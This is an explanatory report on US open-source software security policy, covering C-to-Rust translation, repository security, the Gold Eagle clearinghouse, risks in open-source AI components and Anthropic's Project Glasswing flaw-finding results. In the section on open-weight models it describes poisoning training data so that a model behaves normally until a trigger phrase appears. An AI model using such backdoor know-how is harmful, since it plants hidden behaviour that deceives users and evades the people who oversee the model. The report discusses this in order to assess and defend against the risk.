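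The contest was also easier than everyday maintenance in one respect, because every scored challenge came with a harness, a small program that feeds test inputs to the code. Many real projects don't have one. But the teams' models are now more than a year old, so the results probably understate what such systems can do today. Others can build on the finalists' systems because DARPA required the teams to release them as open source, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper.

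### Translating C into Rust

DARPA's translation programme, TRACTOR, aims to turn C code into Rust of the quality that a skilled programmer would write, according to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*. DARPA announced the programme in July 2024 and started work in June 2025, so it continued after the change of administration. Six teams are trying different mixes of program analysis and machine learning. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that one team, from four American and British universities, received $5 million.

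The case for automation is mainly about cost. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) cited an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines of code would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. Dan Wallach, who manages TRACTOR, used small examples to show that some translations are much better than others. One C program greets the user by a name typed on the command line, and can crash if the name is missing. An existing tool, c2rust, turns its three lines into more than thirty lines of Rust that switch off the safety checks and keep the bug. A programmer's Rust version is about as short as the original and prints an empty name instead of crashing.

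Another of Wallach's examples was a password check that an attacker could defeat by typing a long enough input. Google's Gemini, a language model, translated it into short, safe Rust and removed the flaw.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory tests the teams' tools independently. As Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues (2026) explain in *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators*, it looks at four things, in rough order of importance:

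1. Correctness: the laboratory runs the C program and its translation on the same inputs and compares the results. The teams get some of the test programs six months in advance, while others stay hidden.
2. Safety: it counts the operations that require Rust's "unsafe" mode, in which the compiler's guarantees don't fully apply, and examines what happened to memory errors in the original.
3. Performance.
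4. Style: it assesses whether the result reads like normal Rust, which affects whether anyone will be able to maintain it.

Counting unsafe operations can't replace human judgement. One team's tool produced a safe function and an unsafe wrapper that was supposed to call it, but the wrapper did the whole job itself and never called the safe function. Matching outputs are also limited evidence, because the tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive.

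It is harder to decide what a translator should do with bugs in the original program. If it copies a memory error, the danger remains, but if it silently changes the program's behaviour, it may break something that depends on that behaviour. Okhravi and colleagues consider silent changes the worst option but leave open which option is best. Gemini's password check is an awkward case, since nobody would want the old behaviour back.

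By September 2026 the laboratory had released two sets of test programs and three larger projects that resemble real legacy software, but there were fewer clear results. Wallach said in early 2026 that it was too soon to tell which teams were winning or losing. *ORBIT* (2026), a paper about another translation tool, says the evaluation report on a public set of 150 programs combined the results of all six teams, so readers can't tell which approach works best. The programme's final test will be whether maintainers replace their C code with a translation. Wallach calls that "a high bar", given how few tests many old projects have.

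### Package repositories

CISA and an OpenSSF working group published their principles for package repositories in February 2024. The principles describe four levels of security, 0 to 3, that a repository can use to assess itself. A level 1 repository offers multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Level 2 makes this compulsory for maintainers of critical packages, and level 3 for all maintainers. CISA also announced improvements that five of the most widely used repositories were making.

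It is hard to tell how much difference the principles made. PyPI had already announced in May 2023 that all project maintainers would need two-factor authentication by the end of that year. The principles probably helped spread good practices that the best repositories had already adopted. They may be useful mainly as a list of improvements for smaller repositories to work through and for funders to pay for.

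Repository security improved overall, and Cybersecurity Dive ranked the campaign for it among the most significant developments since Log4Shell. Attacks have still increased. In CyberScoop's June 2026 article *Open-source security is posing challenges governments can’t easily solve*, former CISA official Jack Cable said it seemed that "every week there's a new supply chain compromise". Stronger logins also don't stop someone like Jia Tan, who had earned a maintainer's rights to XZ Utils.

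### What happened to OS3I and CISA's open-source team

CISA's share of the work depended on a few specialists whom open-source developers knew. They set up a channel for sharing information with the people who run repositories and other open-source infrastructure, and used it to respond to the XZ backdoor as events unfolded. By June 2026, CyberScoop reported, the well-known open-source specialists Black, Tim Pepper and Anjana Rajan had left, as had CISA's leading figures on SBOMs and secure design. CISA lost about a third of its employees during 2025.

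CyberScoop also reported that no one had seen any sign of OS3I activity and that few of its participants were still in government. ONCD did not respond to the outlet's questions. No announcement of the group's closure has surfaced, so it seems to have lapsed without a formal decision.

Much of the criticism comes from people who have left the government. Black said that talks with European officials about compatible rules lost momentum when Trump took office. Cable said it would be hard for the government to rebuild its expertise. Both know the work firsthand, but they are judging the administration that replaced the one they served. Cable also now runs Corridor, which sells security for AI coding.

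CISA rejects critics' claim that it has given up on open-source security. In 2025 its spokeswoman, Marci McCarthy, said the agency "remains laser-focused" on the subject. In 2026 its acting director, Nick Andersen, said it was working with partners on open-source security and speeding up hiring in critical areas. Neither of them named a current open-source project or said how many people were working on one.

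The documents partly support each side. Trump's cybersecurity strategy doesn't mention open-source software. But a DHS funding law that Trump signed in April 2026 directs CISA to brief Congress on the value of something like an open-source program office. That provision comes from the Securing Open Source Software Act, a broader bill that has stalled since 2022. The House's annual defence bill also calls for a Pentagon plan to secure its open-source supply chain.

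In June 2025 Trump amended a cybersecurity order that Biden had signed that January. He removed several requirements for software suppliers but kept the instruction for CISA and OMB to advise agencies on how to assess and patch open-source software. CISA's July 2026 guidance followed from the amended order. Some separate parts of the coordinated programme therefore continue, although the programme itself has ended.

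### Gold Eagle

The Trump administration's largest effort in this area is Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. Trump ordered it on June 2, 2026, and the White House launched it on July 14 (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2026, *White House Launches ‘Gold Eagle’ AI-Driven Cybersecurity Vulnerability Clearinghouse*). The administration created it because AI models, such as the one behind Anthropic's Project Glasswing, now find flaws much faster than maintainers can fix them.

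Gold Eagle covers commercial as well as open-source software. Companies take part voluntarily and send reports to VINCE, a system that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs. Automated tools are supposed to remove duplicates, check which flaws are real and rank them. The clearinghouse then coordinates repairs and tells the affected organisations about them. The Treasury leads it, with CISA and the Pentagon, using existing authorities and resources, according to the White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026).

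Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive in August 2026 disagreed about whether Gold Eagle was needed. Alex Stamos, Cable's colleague at Corridor, thought the private sector was already doing a great job. He added that Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws, and he wanted the government to restaff that agency instead. Dan Lorenc, who heads the security company Chainguard, was more favourable, though he might have been expected to see Gold Eagle as a rival because Chainguard runs one of several new industry projects for coordinating repairs. He saw an important role for government in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

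Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, saw "real value if it is executed well" but had several doubts:

- The Software Engineering Institute's team doesn't have enough funded analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months.
- A central store of unrepaired flaws would be an attractive target for hackers.
- The Treasury has neither experience of coordinating repairs nor the trust of researchers and maintainers.

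The lack of analysts looks like the most serious of these problems, and it extends beyond the clearinghouse. Gold Eagle could spare volunteers from reading duplicate reports, and participating experts might help with some repairs. But somebody who understands the project still has to review and release each repair, and the announcement contains no new money for that work. OS3I's plans for memory-safe languages would have prevented some flaws, but far too slowly to help with the present backlog. A month after the launch there was little public information about results, and Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline so that people could later judge whether the clearinghouse had helped.

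### A new National Cyber Director

Any decision to revive OS3I would probably fall to ONCD, which is between permanent directors. Isenstadt and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on November 19 that Sean Cairncross, who had led the office since August 2025, is leaving to give Trump time to get a successor confirmed before Democrats take over the Senate in January. But Geller (2026) wrote in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* that Cairncross had lost favour after clashing with other officials over AI security. Matishak (2026), in *Cyber Director Cairncross out as White House resets cyber leadership*, relayed a report that Stephen Miller, Trump's chief of staff, had pushed for the departure.

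Trump made Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, acting director and then chose her for the permanent post. *'Overwhelming' support leads Trump to lock in Davies for national cyber czar* (Matishak, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is filling in until the Senate votes. WebIndia123's *Trump sends 10 nominations to Senate* (2026) reports that Trump had sent the nomination to the Senate by December 1. Trump has also nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the software company Palantir, to lead CISA.

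## What does the initiative mean for open-source AI components?

The agencies mentioned artificial intelligence once in their Federal Register notice, as a technique that might help people write secure software. The White House summary describes AI the same way and does not treat AI models, or the frameworks that run them, as a class of component that needs securing. Its closest remark is that many "advanced technologies" use open-source software.

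Applying the initiative's remedies to AI is therefore partly an inference, but a reasonable one, because most of an open-source AI system is ordinary software and CISA specialists Cable and Black made the connection in 2024. Their *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don’t Forget the Lessons of Open Source* urged AI developers to learn from existing work on software security. The remedies suit the software around a model well but do much less for the model itself.

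### The software around the model

A hospital that wants a chatbot on its own computers might download a model from a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face, along with free software to run it. The hospital would then have Python packages, a framework that does the arithmetic, and a model file containing the weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training.

The Python packages handle tasks such as searching documents and connecting the model to other programs. They come from PyPI and bring their own dependencies, so this layer has the same problems as any other software. SBOMs would list what the hospital has installed, and a well-protected repository would make it harder for an attacker to tamper with a package. Paid maintenance would help the small projects run by one or two people. Memory-safe languages would add little, since Python is already memory-safe.

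Frameworks are a better target for memory safety. Programmers use PyTorch and TensorFlow from Python, which is memory-safe, but the inner parts are largely written in C++ for speed, so most of a calculation may run in code that isn't memory-safe. CISA, the FBI and their partners in Australia and Canada have pressed software makers to plan for memory safety in outside components as well as their own code, which for an AI company would include its framework.

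Rewriting a whole framework would be extremely expensive, because much of the code is tuned to particular chips. Kelly Shortridge's test for choosing what to rewrite would put the parts that read untrusted files first. For example, researchers at the data company Databricks found in 2024 that a malformed model file could make llama.cpp, a popular C++ program for running models on ordinary computers, write outside its buffer. Large companies already pay engineers to work on the main frameworks, so public money would probably do more good in the smaller libraries those frameworks depend on.

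Model files pose a separate security risk. Many older PyTorch models use pickle, Python's format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain instructions that Python runs when it opens the file, so an attacker who uploads a doctored model can run code on the computer of anyone who loads it, even if they never run the model. Memory-safe languages don't prevent this, because Python is working as designed, as Log4j was when attackers exploited it.

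The best remedy is a safer format, such as Safetensors, which stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them. In 2025 PyTorch also changed its default settings to block most instructions in a pickle file unless the user turns the protection off. Both fit "secure by default configurations", an option the RFI listed under reducing whole classes of flaws.

Cable and Black wanted platforms that distribute AI code, models, weights or training data to work towards the package-repository principles of CISA (2024). Stronger logins on these sites would make it harder to replace a well-known developer's model with a harmful one. Someone could still upload a harmful model under a new name, so the sites also need to scan what they host.

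### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets programs use language models from many companies through one interface. In March 2026, attackers published two versions of it on PyPI containing code that stole passwords and access keys. One version ran that code whenever Python started, even if no program was using LiteLLM. As with XZ Utils, the malicious code was only in the published packages. PyPI removed both versions within hours.

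LiteLLM's developers believed that the attackers had stolen the project's publishing credentials through Trivy, an open-source security scanner that the project ran during its build to find dangerous dependencies. Attackers had compromised Trivy a few days earlier.

Memory-safe code would have made no difference. Two-factor authentication would not have been enough either, because it protects a person's login, while automated builds often upload packages with a stored key that needs no second factor. Trusted publishing would have left no lasting key to steal, because it replaces the stored key with a permission that lasts for minutes and works only from the project's approved build. In 2024, CISA listed it among the improvements that Maven Central was considering, and PyPI already offered it.

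Trusted publishing still depends on an uncompromised build. In December 2024 attackers tampered with the approved build of Ultralytics, a computer-vision package, to publish malicious versions. A compromised scanner inside LiteLLM's build might have allowed a similar attack. Automatic checks on every upload would have been a useful second defence, and the Python Software Foundation had wanted to build them with the federal grant it gave up in 2025.

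SBOMs would have helped with the clean-up. Many developers had LiteLLM only because another package needed it, and they could have used an SBOM with exact version numbers to check whether they had one of the two bad releases. More money for maintainers looks less relevant here than it was for XZ Utils, since a start-up called BerriAI develops LiteLLM. Of the initiative's remedies, repository security would have helped the most.

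The case also fits a pattern described in *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026), in which Mario Vuksan argued that nearly all of the year's incidents involving AI agents came through the software supply chain. Vuksan co-founded ReversingLabs, which sells supply-chain security, so he has a reason to emphasise this. But an agent that can install packages without approval does give attackers more chances, and the repository is one of the few places to stop a bad package before it reaches every agent.

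### Open-weight models

Programmers write source code for people as well as machines, so a reviewer could find the missing check that caused Heartbleed. A large model's weights are billions of numbers, and no single number corresponds to a rule or a decision. Researchers can trace some of a model's behaviour to its weights, but nobody can yet certify from the weights that a model has no hidden behaviour.

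An attacker could plant such behaviour during training. In May 2025 the National Security Agency, CISA and several allied agencies named maliciously modified, or "poisoned", data as one of the main risks to AI systems. An attacker who can add documents to the training data might train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input. In October 2025 Anthropic, an AI company, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor of this kind in models of several sizes. Ordinary tests would probably miss the backdoor because the testers don't know the phrase.

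AI models are also harder to repair than conventional software. The OpenSSL team could show anyone exactly what it had changed, whereas a model's developer has to train the model further and test whether the unwanted behaviour has gone, which is weaker evidence that the repair worked. Other people may also have built their own versions on the old weights, and each of those needs its own repair.

An SBOM can record which model a product contains, and a digital signature can show that the file is the one its developer released, but neither shows what the model will do. CISA has issued guidance on SBOMs for AI, but CyberMaterial, a security news site, points out that such an SBOM lists what a vendor claims is in the system and gives "visibility but not assurance".

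In 2024, Cable and Black wrote that they valued open models, but warned that people who get the weights and training code without the training data have little ability to find or fix a model's vulnerabilities. They suggested that developers could improve on this by training on public data or in a way that outsiders can verify.

CISA turned this concern into advice for federal agencies on July 30, 2026, in *Open Source Software: Security Principles and Practices*. The guide describes ordinary open-source software as no more or less risky than other software and easier for agencies to inspect. It recommends judging a project by its code and dependencies, its community, its conduct and its default configuration. An agency can apply the last three criteria to an open-weight model, but it would learn far less from inspecting the weights than from inspecting code.

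The guide therefore advises agencies to approach "open source" AI systems differently, because the licences "do not require the level of transparency needed" to judge whether a system is trustworthy, according to CyberScoop's *CISA issues recommendations to federal agencies on open-source software security*. *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies* (Jamison, 2026) explains that an agency should class a system as open source for risk management only if it can verify that the key components, including the training data, are transparent. Otherwise, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026), it should treat the system as proprietary software with incomplete provenance (an incomplete record of where it came from) and apply stricter controls.

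Aeva Black, who had left the government by then, told CyberScoop that the guide showed a "grounded understanding" of open source, and singled out its advice about unverifiable models on sensitive networks. The advice is sensible, but most leading open-weight models would count as unverifiable because their developers keep the training data private. "Proprietary" also doesn't suit a free download well, since there may be no seller to answer questions or supply repairs. But an agency that runs a model on its own machines gets protections that few online AI services offer, because it can keep its data there and the developer can't change the model without the agency's knowledge.

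Publishing a model's training data would let outsiders search it for poisoned documents, and search again whenever the model did something suspicious. They could still easily overlook a few hundred such documents, because a large model learns from trillions of words.

The Republican chairs of two House committees treated open-weight models as a national security issue. In a joint report of November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that use of Chinese models was already widespread across the American economy and often hard to track. They also warned that the models' behaviour and security could differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. In *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, Smalley (2026) reported that their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the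 coding tool Cursor, and that these companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

The chairs compared the models to telephone-network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which was cheap, spread widely and proved slow and expensive to remove. They recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The comparison is only partly convincing. Network equipment depends on its maker for updates and is physically difficult to replace. A company can run a downloaded model without contacting its developer and can often switch to another with modest software changes, though switching is harder if it has heavily customised the model.

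The worry about hidden behaviour is better founded, but it applies to any model whose training outsiders cannot check. An American model with secret training data would also fail CISA's test. The chairs want the United States to build its own competitive open-weight models, which would reduce dependence on China but would not make models easier to verify unless the developers published their training data. Their call to find out which models are running is closer to OS3I's work, and SBOMs could help with that, although they do not describe how a model behaves.

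### Project Glasswing and the patching backlog

The agencies were originally interested in using AI to secure software, and AI tools for this have improved quickly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners use the Claude Mythos Preview model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself.

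The figures below come from Anthropic's first *Project Glasswing* update (2026) and its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The May column covers only flaws rated high or critical, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 (high or critical) | November 2, 2026 (all severities) |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from AI | 6,202 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
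| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 629 |

The 6,202 figure is the model's own estimate. People checked 1,752 of the candidates and found that 1,094 were high or critical. CyberScoop put the number reported to maintainers at 502 instead of 530. The November reports also include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers without the usual independent check.

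Ordinary delays account for part of the gap between discovery and repair. A person must first reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is and write a report. The maintainers then have to design, test and release a fix, which took two weeks on average for the serious flaws. Anthropic's policy gave them 90 days before it published the details, and the May count came only about six weeks after the project's launch. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic probably missed a few fixes.

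Delay doesn't explain everything, though. Maintainers had patched 14% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Many of the November reports were probably recent, so this doesn't prove that the problem had grown. But Anthropic acknowledged in May that its findings were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem", and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. By mid-November some serious reports had passed the 90-day limit without publication, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). An even larger queue of roughly 28,000 candidates had received neither an independent check nor a direct report.

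VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much more critical. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's detailed ledger, about a third of the dashboard's total. It also found about 1,650 duplicates. It traced 442 entries in the public CVE catalogue to Anthropic, around 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of only two of these flaws being used in attacks.

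The low number of attacks is weak evidence that the flaws are harmless, since Anthropic keeps the details private so that maintainers can act first. The duplicates and curl's experience are stronger criticisms. Somebody has to read each duplicate, and curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service were not vulnerabilities. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine. That service sends findings without human review, so its record doesn't contradict the 94% accuracy that Anthropic reports for findings checked by its outside firms. But those firms also count real bugs that a maintainer may see no reason to fix.

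Other projects are under the same pressure. *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (Poireault, 2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to roughly 70. Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, called its private security list "almost entirely unmanageable" because researchers using the same AI tools kept reporting the same flaws. The complaint used to be that AI reports were mostly worthless, but many are now correct, which makes them harder to ignore. OpenSSF's *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026) advises maintainers on handling the surge in reports and recommends AI as an aid to reviewing code, but warns that it won't solve all their problems.

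Glasswing's results support the initiative's emphasis on memory safety. About two-thirds of the CVE entries on Anthropic's dashboard are memory-safety flaws. That is close to the share at Microsoft and Chromium, though Anthropic's sample also includes many C and C++ projects. A memory-safe language greatly reduces these errors but does not rule them out, since one such flaw was in Firecracker, which is written in Rust.

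Maintainers will soon have less time to fix flaws before they are made public. For flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, Anthropic will shorten the period before publication from 90 days to 30 for high or critical flaws and 45 for the rest, with exceptions for software that is slow to repair. Its reason is that when one model can find a flaw, others increasingly can too, so the flaw is unlikely to stay secret for months. That is a good argument for speed, but the shorter deadlines put more of the burden on maintainers. Anthropic offers them free tools, suggests repairs where it can and promises to agree on a pace before sending a project many reports. But none of this pays maintainers for the repairs, as respondents to the RFI had wanted funders to do.
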